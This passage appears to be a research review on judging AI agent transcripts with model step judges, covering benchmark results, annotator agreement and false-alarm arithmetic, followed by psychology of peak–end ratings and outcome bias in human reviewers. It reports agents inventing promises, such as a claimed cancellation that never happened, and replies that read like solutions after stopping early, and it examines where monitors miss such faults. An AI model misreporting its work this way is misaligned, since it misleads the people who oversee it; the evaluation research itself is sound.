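The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. On recall alone it would have been the best judge in the test, but it flagged so many runs that it can't help identify which ones went wrong. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it might help an engineer who already knows that a run went wrong.

The 14B step judge mostly missed the four invented promises. It flagged one, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but no cancellation appears anywhere else in the transcript. The judge approved each of the six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Asking a judge to check every step evidently doesn't guarantee that it will check the last one against the others.

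Agents' own mistakes are also harder to catch than planted ones. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 requests, and the program with fixed rules found 13 faulty runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step judge flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops in the planted set. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read like a solution, which never happened in the planted faults. The true detection rate is very uncertain with only 13 cases, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the results on planted faults overstate how well the judge detects real ones.

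A more elaborate judge did well on a broader set of planted faults. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested it on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs with 13 kinds of fault, including fabricated claims and simulated cheating. One part of the judge searches the transcript and the end state for evidence, and another checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. The judge caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. Rival judges did worse even with the full transcript, so the method of checking probably matters as much as access to the transcript. However, the faults were planted, and the same team built the judge and the test.

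### Finding errors in real transcripts

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had specialists mark 841 errors in 148 transcripts from web-search and programming tasks. They marked errors by span, a unit of recorded work such as one call to the model or a tool, so a single step can contain two spans. The best judge at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for locating errors in the search tasks and 23.8% in the programming tasks, whose transcripts are much longer. When it also had to name the type of error, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. Three of the eight models couldn't process the full set of programming transcripts.

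A year later, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reported far better results on the same transcripts from judging each span in a separate request. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, location accuracy was 82.3% on the search tasks and 86.0% on the programming tasks. GPT-5.4 scored only 29.2% and 7.0% when it received the whole transcript at once, even though Madvil and colleagues left out the transcripts too long for it.

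The gap is impressive but hard to interpret. Madvil and colleagues were testing their own company's product, and they define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that the specialists had also marked. Sanayei and colleagues use the same name for the share of marked spans that the judge finds. If a transcript has five marked spans and a judge flags only one of them, the judge scores 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second. So the 82.3% doesn't measure how many errors the system missed.

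By the first definition, a judge that flagged every span would score roughly 39% on the search tasks and 19% on the programming tasks, because those are the shares of spans with a marked error. GPT-5.4 scored lower than that when given the whole transcript, which suggests that it often named a neighbouring span. The way the spans were labelled makes this mistake easy. In one transcript, an agent repeatedly called a tool with the same malformed input, and the specialists marked the error on the tool call in two steps and on the model call in the next two. GPT-5.4 was much better at identifying which kinds of error a transcript contained, so some of its disagreement with the specialists is probably about which span to flag.

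Judging spans one at a time can also miss errors. In an example with four, it caught a malformed tool call and a made-up answer but missed a poor search and a series of repeated calls. Madvil and colleagues found those two by having other judges look at the agent's work as a whole, so their system combines step scoring with a form of whole-run judgement.

Newer judges still struggle to find a particular error in a long run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to name the first mistake in runs averaging about 30 steps. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on tasks in a computer terminal. That is far better than guessing, which would succeed a few per cent of the time, but accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

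### Faults that span several turns

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They distinguish faults visible in a single turn, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, from faults that appear only when a reviewer compares turns. For example, a customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A reviewer has to remember the price from three turns earlier to notice that the agent has changed it. In another conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after putting milky drinks in the cart, and asks the agent to confirm anyway.

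Zhang, Wang and Lei rate the automatic judge as moderately good at catching most single-turn faults and poor to almost useless at catching the others. These are ratings of typical examples, not measured rates. The "one in five" figure in their paper's title is also uncertain because it rests partly on a batch in which the automatic system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (95% interval 6% to 55%).

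In a batch of 100 conversations, a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects and the system reported none. This is weak evidence about the judge, because the program that decided whether a conversation failed used only crashes and a few fixed checks, not the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, which mostly involve several turns. The judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no better category.

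The judge may therefore be quite good at detecting faults across turns, or it may just write notes on many conversations, faulty or not. It wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, whereas two people who read a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11% of them. Nobody measured how often the notes were right, or how often the judge wrote one about a sound conversation. The same measurements are missing from Mohammadi's experiment, which makes its recall figures misleading.

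The two human reviewers also missed defects. They agreed that 8 conversations were defective and disagreed on another 8. In 7 of those disagreements, one reviewer had overlooked a real defect, so a judge that disagrees with a human reviewer is sometimes right.

### How often people agree on a step

A judge can't agree with everyone if people disagree about which steps are wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two specialists independently labelled each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement). In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators decided whether each action of a computer-operating agent served the user's task. Other benchmarks, including *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), *CodeTracer* (2026) and *Failure as a Process* (2026), focus on the step that caused a failure.

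| Benchmark | What people marked | Kappa | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | Step that caused the failure | 0.91 | Three annotators |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Whether each action was on task | 0.84 | One annotator first removed uninformative steps |
| *Failure as a Process* | Several labels on failed coding runs | 0.78–0.94 | Both annotators corrected the same draft by a model |
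| Fan and colleagues | Helpful, neutral or wrong | 0.77 | Annotators could see labels suggested by models |
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake | 0.73 | Two annotators worked independently |
| *CodeTracer* | Decision that set off the failure | 0.73 | Based on 15% of the runs |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, programming | Step that caused the failure | 0.67 | Excludes runs on which no two annotators agreed |

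People agree well above chance, but some of these figures overstate how well. The programming figure for *TRAJDEBUG* leaves out 24 of 110 runs (22%) because three annotators had chosen three different steps. Shared drafts and suggestions can also lead people to the same answer. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without suggestions, and the new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. That is lower than 89.1%, but not by enough to suggest that the original annotators had mostly copied the models.

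Fan and colleagues also had annotators mark as wrong every step that depends on an earlier error, until the agent corrects that error. If two people agree on the first error, they will also agree on most of the steps after it, so the 89.1% partly counts one agreement several times.

*TRAIL* instead bases its claim of high agreement on a review of finished labels, in which reviewers changed about 5% of the spans. This is weaker evidence, because reviewers may leave an existing label alone when in doubt. The 5% is also a larger change than it sounds, because only 29% of the spans contain a marked error.

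Model judges are noticeably less reliable than people. The best of the 20 that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Judges were too generous overall and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly reports that, in all three of its test settings, automatic judges agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

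### Does the marked step matter?

Even a step that everyone marks as the first mistake may not be the step that made the run fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting a coding agent from different points in 47 of its failed runs. The share of restarts from a given point that succeed estimates the chance of success there, which is the V in the earlier discussion of progress scores. They used about 331 restarts per run.

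Four model judges marked 162 first mistakes in these runs. The measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of them (66%), and only 7 were at the step where it fell most. The step with the largest fall often looked harmless. In one run, successful restarts dropped from 9 in 32 to none when the agent searched for a file and settled on the wrong part of the program. Judges tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated or acted on the wrong idea.

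The 66% doesn't mean that two thirds of the labels were wrong. Shen and colleagues usually restarted 16 times on each side of a marked step, and with so few restarts, a real fall in the chance of success from 35% to 25% would look like no fall about a third of the time. Of the 162 labels, 43 came after the run was already lost, when the chance of success had little room to fall but the agent could still make mistakes. A step can also be wrong without affecting success, as run A shows. The experiment is a good reason not to use first-mistake labels to decide when to restart an agent, but it is much less relevant to a shop that wants to know whether the agent followed the rules.

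In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so those runs may not have had a single decisive mistake. In simulated repetitions, Shen and colleagues' own method picked the same decisive step only 28% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also included ten successful runs. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each flagged a mistake in 8 of them, while a human annotator flagged at most one. Successful runs can contain real mistakes, so some of these flags may be right. But a team that used either model to reject runs with mistakes would reject most of its successful runs.

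### Using step labels to choose between runs

Imperfect step labels can still help to pick the best of several attempts. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each research question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode chose an attempt that it thought had succeeded, it was right 56.6% of the time. Choosing the attempt with the highest share of good steps gave 54.7%. The best method was to keep the attempts that seemed successful and then compare their steps, which gave 64.2%. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 56.6%, 54.7% and 58.5%. The percentages all match multiples of 1/53, so there were probably 53 questions, in which case Gemini's gain came from a single question. Step labels seem to work better as an addition to outcome judgements than as a replacement.

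Those runs were short, mostly under ten steps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their step labels and used it to choose among much longer runs. Compared with a single attempt, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. It also rose from 50.1% to 53.2% on biology tasks, which Scout had not seen in training. None of the larger general-purpose judges did as well, so a judge trained for this purpose can be useful even when runs are long.

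### How small errors add up

A few wrong step labels do little harm when the labels are used to choose between attempts, as long as the best run still scores highest. They do much more harm when a single flag fails a run. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. A faultless run of n steps then passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50, 13% for 100 and about 1.8% for 200. To pass 95% of faultless 200-step runs, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 3,900.

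A 2% error rate is not pessimistic. Fan and colleagues' specialists disagreed with each other on 10.9% of steps, which would come to about 22 steps in a run of 200. Mohammadi's result was no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but those runs had only six steps, and the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6% of runs. If the true rate were 3.6%, and errors were independent and equally common at every step, about 70% of faultless 200-step runs would be marked as failures.

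The evaluator could tolerate a few flags. At a 2% error rate, a faultless run of 200 steps gets four flags on average, and a rule that allows up to eight would pass about 98% of such runs. But it would also pass about 95% of runs with one real violation, even if the judge never missed a violation, because one more flag rarely pushes the total above eight. It would be better to have a person or a more careful judge review the flagged steps, which is much less work than reviewing all 200.

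### When errors are correlated

A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misunderstands a rule or an unfamiliar tool, it may flag every step that involves it. Suppose that the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of sound steps in nine runs out of ten, but 15.5% in the tenth because the agent works in a way it doesn't understand. The average is still 2%. The chance that a faultless 200-step run passes is now

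0.9 × 0.995²⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.845²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or 33% instead of 1.8%. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either every step of a run or none, 98% pass.

Correlation therefore makes a strict gate reject fewer good runs, but it also makes the errors less fair. The runs that confuse the judge get about 31 false flags each and almost always fail. If one agent works in that style more often than another, it will look worse however many runs the evaluator collects, because more runs reduce random error but don't correct a mistake the judge keeps repeating.

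Shared errors also weaken the usual remedy, a majority vote among several judges. If three independent judges each wrongly flagged 2% of sound steps, a majority would wrongly flag only 0.12%, and 79% of faultless 200-step runs would pass, but real judges share too many errors to achieve this. Mohammadi took three samples from the 14B model, and in 32 of the 42 runs where the majority missed an invented promise, all three missed it. Voting tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain. Using related models may be little better, since GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs that Shen and colleagues showed them. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21, which suggests that judges from different generations make more varied choices but doesn't show that either model is right.

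Agents' own mistakes also come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. An evaluator could therefore fail a run only when the judge flags two steps in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 2% per step, about 92% of faultless 200-step runs would pass, and the judge would still have several chances to detect an error that the agent keeps building on. But clustered false alarms would still cause faultless runs to fail, and the rule would usually miss an isolated violation. In run A, only the fourth step is faulty, so the run would almost never fail even if the judge always detected the skipped check.

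## How people rate an experience after it ends

An evaluator who doesn't want one mistaken flag to fail a good run can ask a person to give the whole run a single rating. That person has to turn hundreds of events into one number. Psychologists have studied how people do this with their own pleasures and pains. In a typical experiment, people report how they feel at each moment of an episode and then rate the whole episode when it is over.

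Two findings from this research matter for whole-run judgements. The first, the peak–end rule, is that people's later rating of an episode follows its most intense moment and its final moment. In its simplest form,

predicted rating = (peak + end) ÷ 2.

The second, duration neglect, is that the length of an episode has little effect on its later rating.

### Films and snapshots

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested whether people judge a past experience by adding up all its moments or by averaging a few remembered snapshots. If people add, they should rate 90 seconds of an unpleasant film about three times as bad as 30 seconds, but if they average, they should rate the two about the same. The study showed 32 students twelve short, plotless clips. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were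 unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about half a minute and another about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line.

Tripling the length of the unpleasant clips raised the average displeasure only from 55 to 65. Even this increase may have had little to do with length itself. The students felt worse the longer an unpleasant clip went on, so the long versions also had worse peaks and endings. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the end, the correlation between length and overall rating was −0.02 for the unpleasant clips and 0.06 for the pleasant ones. The students had noticed the difference in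 length, estimating on average that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

These results are better evidence for duration neglect than for the special importance of endings. In the unpleasant clips, the peak and the end correlated at 0.91, and the end added no predictive power beyond the peak. In the pleasant clips, the peak and the end each contributed separately to the prediction.

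In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips by how much each would add to the overall pleasantness or unpleasantness of a videotape. Some knew about this task before they watched, and others learned of it only afterwards. For the unpleasant clips, a clip's length correlated with its rank at 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Fredrickson and Kahneman had expected this drop because they thought people forget how impatient a long clip made them sooner than they forget its images.

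### A hand in cold water

If people judge an episode by its worst and last moments, adding some milder pain at the end should improve their memory of it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this with 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15°C without his knowledge. Half the students did the short trial first. After both trials, the experimenter told the students that they would have to repeat one and could choose which.

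Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. In a second version of the experiment, where people did not report their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 chose it. Across both versions, two thirds chose the long trial, with a 95% interval of 55% to 77%.

The students in the main experiment had reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only five of them chose it. The peak–end rule predicts this difference, because without relief the two trials have the same peak and the same end.

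The students who felt relief reported an average discomfort of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. The table compares three ways of rating their trials, assuming for simplicity that discomfort stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily.

| Way of rating | Short trial | Long trial | Less bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (discomfort × minutes) | 8.5 | 11.7 | Short |
| Average | 8.5 | 7.8 | Long |
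| Peak and end | 8.5 | 6.5 | Long |

The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people add up their moments of pain. It can't show whether they use the peak and the end or the plain average, since both predict that people will prefer the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one, followed by half a minute more. In the formal theory of adding moments, an extra unpleasant period can never improve an episode. *Back to Bentham?* reports evidence against the idea that the students got something in return, such as stronger relief or the satisfaction of passing a harder test. They took their hands out as soon as they could, and relief was stronger after the short trial. On average, the students also said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall.

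Seventeen participants correctly identified the longer trial, nine noticed no difference in length, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one. Their choices correlated only weakly with these answers (0.16), but strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80).

A person might still accept more pain now for a better memory later, which would be reasonable if the memory lasted for years. But nothing the students said suggests that they were doing this.

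### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a painful medical examination. Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and later rated the total pain. The examinations lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, so a patient adding up the pain would have had good reason to consider length. Yet the correlation with ratings of total pain was only 0.03 for length, compared with 0.67 for the average of peak and end discomfort.

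Patients were not choosing between procedures here, and those with long examinations could have differed from the others in many ways. A later trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, which was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than the examination itself. Patients who had the longer procedure rated it as less unpleasant overall, and Armitage (2025) notes in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that more of them came back for a repeat colonoscopy.

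In this case the distorted memory was useful, because repeat examinations can catch disease early. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide which procedure caused less pain would have picked the wrong one.

### Peak and end or the plain average

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from this research. Peak and end together correlated with later ratings at 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66), so they account for about a third of the variation in ratings. They predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, but only about as well as the average of all moments. The episode's length had essentially no effect.

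If reviewers judge the steps of a run as people judge the moments of an experience, their overall rating might follow either the average step or the peak (the most intense step) and the end. If it followed the average, one disastrous step among a thousand would barely lower the rating, just as it barely lowers a mean of step scores. If it followed the peak and the end, the disaster would lower the rating a lot however long the run was, but so would a clumsy last step. In both cases, doubling the number of steps and faults might not change the rating.

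Researchers find it hard to separate the two explanations because the average includes the peak and the end, and because people who suffer more at one moment tend to suffer more at the others. Suppose an episode has n moments whose ratings vary equally from person to person, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The last moment then correlates with the average at

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n).

If an episode has ten moments whose ratings vary equally and correlate with one another at 0.6, the rating of the last moment correlates with the average at √0.64 = 0.8. People who rated the episode strictly by its average would therefore appear to follow its ending closely, although the ending counted for no more than any other moment. *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which peak, end and average were often highly correlated.

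In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 324 patients at a hospital for traditional Chinese medicine. Patients' trust in their doctor correlated at 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of the consultation process and 0.83 with their rating of its high points. These differences are so small that the survey hardly supports a special role for the end. The patients also gave all these ratings on one occasion, so a generally contented patient would have rated everything highly.

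*Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018) distinguished better between the explanations. In this study, 401 people added up numbers as they appeared on a screen, in five to nine blocks of 15 sums. The first and last blocks were of medium difficulty and the hardest was always somewhere in the middle, so the task never ended with its hardest part. People rated their effort and discomfort after each block, then rated the total a few minutes after the task.

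For discomfort, the later rating correlated at 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end and 0.86 with the average. Peak and end together explained 73% of the variation in later ratings, and the average alone explained about 74%. Using all three explained 3.8 percentage points more than peak and end, and 2.4 points more than the average, so each of these two predictors contains a little information that the other lacks. A researcher who had measured only one of the two would still have thought it a nearly complete explanation. When Hsu and colleagues considered peak and end together, the peak had more than twice the weight of the end.

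The randomly assigned number of blocks had no detectable effect on the ratings. But the longest task was less than twice as long as the shortest, which is a narrow range for testing duration neglect.

The end mattered more when people said whether they would do another such task. Final discomfort predicted their answers and peak discomfort added nothing, but the two together explained only 5% of the variation. How well people thought they had done explained a further 8%, while their actual accuracy made no significant difference.

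In a study of a word-learning app, by contrast, the average rating across pages was only weakly related to the overall rating. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn either four or eight English words, which took about 61 and 115 seconds respectively. The students then watched a recording of their screen, rated how they had felt on each page and rated the whole task. The overall rating correlated at 0.76 with the average of the peak and end ratings, but at only 0.31 with the average of all page ratings. The two groups gave similar overall ratings, but with 16 students in each, the study could have missed a fairly large effect of length.

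In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li brightened the app's pages with colour and cartoon figures. Students who saw the ordinary pages rated the task 1.60 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4. The average rose to 2.60 when Xie and Li brightened the page that announces the task is complete, which they had chosen as the likely peak, and to 2.69 when they brightened the final check-in page instead. Brightening both pages gave 2.87, hardly more than brightening one.

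This shows that a better page can raise the overall rating, but improving any page also raises the average. To show that the peak and end carry extra weight, Xie and Li would have needed another group that saw an equally large improvement to an ordinary page in the middle. The two pages they chose are also consecutive, at the end of the task, so both changes improved its ending.

### Where the end counts for less

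An ending may matter because of what it means rather than because it comes last. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which Fredrickson had people talk with a new acquaintance for three half-hour sessions. Some believed that the third session was their last, and others expected to meet again another day. Among those who believed it was the last, people's view of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt during that session. The others' views showed no such match, although the session was just as recent for them.

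Tully and Meyvis also doubted that people automatically give the last moment extra weight. They reproduced results that look like an end effect but found evidence that other processes caused them. Hsu and colleagues suggest that task design may explain some of the disagreement, because many experiments put the easy or difficult part at the beginning or end.

A trial of 92 adults taking an exercise test can be hard to reconcile with the peak–end rule, though less so than it first appears. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, Elmberg, Ekström and colleagues (2020) stopped the test at maximum effort for 45 people and had the other 47 pedal gently for two more minutes. The gentle ending reduced breathlessness at the end from 6.5 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale, but half an hour later the two groups remembered almost the same breathlessness,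 5.7 and 5.5.

The peak–end formula predicts a difference of only about 0.5, because both groups had the same peak. The observed difference was 0.22, with a 95% interval of −0.45 to 0.90, so the comparison can't rule out the prediction. The stronger evidence comes from the 47 people who had the gentle ending. Their peak breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in the breathlessness they remembered, and adding their breathlessness at the end explained no more. The wording may have contributed, since people could easily take "How breathless were you during the exercise test?" to mean the worst moment.

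Longer and more varied experiences fit the peak-end rule less well. Li and colleagues review a study of whole days, with samples from three countries. The average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how they rated the day. People largely ignored how the day ended. Average happiness was also the best predictor for holidays of 2 to 16 days. For meals, peaks and ends had minimal effects.

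These results are consistent with duration neglect, because a person who weights each part of a day by its length is still averaging, and could rate a good week no higher than a good day. People do consider length when something draws their attention to it, as waiting does in a clinic. Kahneman and colleagues also expected length to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated.

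Strijbosch and colleagues showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with pleasant and unpleasant parts. The viewer is an android whose makers celebrate its awakening before one of them kills the other and switches the android off. The students retold the story, rated the whole film and then rated each part. Straight after the film, the rating of its most pleasant part explained 42% of the variation in how pleasant students found the whole, compared with 29% for the average rating of the parts. The unpleasant ending did not reliably predict the overall rating. About a week later, the average explained 46%, and the peak and end together explained 29%. The students rated the parts from memory as well, so those ratings may not match what they felt while watching.

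Peaks and ends also lose influence as time passes. In a study of holidays that Strijbosch and colleagues summarise, peaks and ends predicted people's ratings the day after the holiday and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. Li and colleagues explain that by then people rely more on general knowledge about the event than on particular moments. In research on well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects also depended on whether the question was general or specific, and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week.

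The evidence is stronger for duration neglect than for a special role for endings. The peak–end rule predicts ratings best for short, intense episodes with a clear finish that people rate soon afterwards. A long agent run with many kinds of work is more like a day or a holiday than a minute in cold water, which is a reason to expect people's overall rating to be close to an average of the whole run.

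### From feelings to transcripts

If a reviewer scored the three refund runs by the peak–end rule, with the worst step as the "peak", run A would score (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.5, run B 0.7 and run C 0.2. That ranking is defensible, but the rule gives too much weight to the last step and ignores the number of faults. Run A would have scored 0.1 if its fault had come at step 10, the last step, instead of step 4. A run with fifty faults as serious as the skipped check and a clean last step would score 0.5, the same as run A, which had one.

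Reviewers may not behave like this. The people in these experiments rated what they had felt, whereas a transcript reviewer rates what an agent did. A reviewer doesn't feel a skipped eligibility check and will notice it only if they know the rule. The patients and students also had to rely on memory, but a reviewer can reread step 4, count the faults and check the transcript against a list before rating the run.

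The doctors and nurses who attended the colonoscopies also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings depended on the worst and final moments, not on the length of the procedure. When doctors were asked whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the procedure's length.

The effect also appears when people only read a record of someone else's discomfort. Varey and Kahneman gave people a series of numbers that supposedly recorded another person's discomfort every five minutes, on a scale from 0 to 10. Peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in how bad readers thought the episodes were, and length added only 3 percentage points. Readers judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it contained the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. They were still rating suffering rather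 than conduct.

Comparing episodes directly helped. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people choosing between descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always chose the short one, while most people who rated such descriptions one at a time made the usual mistake. An evaluator could likewise ask reviewers to compare two runs instead of rating each separately. But the trials were easy to compare because the 90-second one was the 60-second one plus some extra pain. Two transcripts of several hundred steps rarely differ so simply, and a reviewer who can't line them up step by step may compare overall impressions instead, as the students did with their memories of cold water.

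## How people rate the conduct of others and of AI systems

A transcript reviewer often knows how a run turned out before deciding how well the agent worked. In run A, for example, a reviewer who knows the customer was entitled to the refund may consider the skipped eligibility check less serious. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as better when it turns out well.

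### One decision with two results

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports an experiment in which 20 students read short descriptions of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. Across seven pairs of cases like this, the version with the good result scored 0.70 points higher.

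That figure may understate the bias, because each student saw both versions of every case and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case.

| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference | Effect size (d) |
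|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.10 would mean that about 78% of the time, someone who read about a success gave a higher rating than someone who read about a failure. The original experiment's effect sizes for these cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

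Most people in the newer study thought the result should count, and the average rating of its relevance was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many may therefore have been judging whether the operation was a good thing to have done, rather than whether the decision was sensible at the time. But they rated the result's relevance after rating the decision, so some may have been defending a rating they had already given.

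People who say outcomes should not count also show the bias. The 44 participants who told Aiyer and colleagues this gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether the result should count, and seven said they should ignore it. As a group, those seven had still favoured the successful decisions. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the result, but each had rated the successful versions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Instructing reviewers to disregard the outcome is therefore unlikely to remove the bias on its own.

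### Luck and hidden information

Readers of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran an experiment with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Even the safe choice got a lower rating (9.3 instead of 15.1) when raters learned that the gamble would have won.

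In another experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the next card was red. The classmate chose twice. In one version, the classmate first chose a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then an ordinary deck. When both cards were red, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate keep choosing for them, and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

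The losing classmate had made the better decisions. A black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch to the ordinary deck, and a red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck. An evaluator who chooses between agents based on a few results can make the same mistake as the students.

The bias also affects forecasts, though perhaps not by much. Baron and Hershey had people predict a doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, after telling them that other staff performed the operation. The predictions averaged 3.4 points higher when the decision had turned out well. This result excludes people who thought the outcome was relevant to competence.

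One possible cause is that a patient's death draws attention to the risk of death, making it seem a stronger argument against operating. Baron and Hershey found signs of this in some of their cases but not others. If the same thing happens with transcripts, a reviewer would look for careless steps only after a wrong refund.

Skipping a required check is more like breaking a rule than taking a medical risk, and the evidence on whether results affect how people judge rule-breaking is mixed. In two studies of business students, *Assessing ethical behavior* found that the results people achieved influenced ratings of how ethically they had behaved. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an earlier finding that chance results change how ethical a decision seems.

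Outcome bias can also lower the ratings of careful people. Audit supervisors tend to give lower ratings to staff whose extra checks find nothing than to staff whose checks find an error, although neither group could know in advance what the checks would find. The agent in run B checked an order that turned out to be eligible. A reviewer with the same bias might see that check as a wasted step and miss the main difference between run B and run A.

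### Endings of other people's lives

People also give extra weight to the end when they rate others. In three studies, *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* asked people how desirable various lives were. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as more desirable than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, which the paper calls the "James Dean effect" after the film star who died at 24. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years were added at the end.

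Both preferences could arise if people rate a life by its average year. Suppose a life has 30 years that each rate 9 out of 10, and someone adds five years that rate 6. The total rises from 270 to 300, but the average falls from 9 to about 8.6. However, the average would fall just as much if the five years came in the middle, and the studies found a weaker effect there. This is better evidence that endings matter specially than most experiments on pain and pleasure provide, because few of those compared the same change at the end and in the middle.

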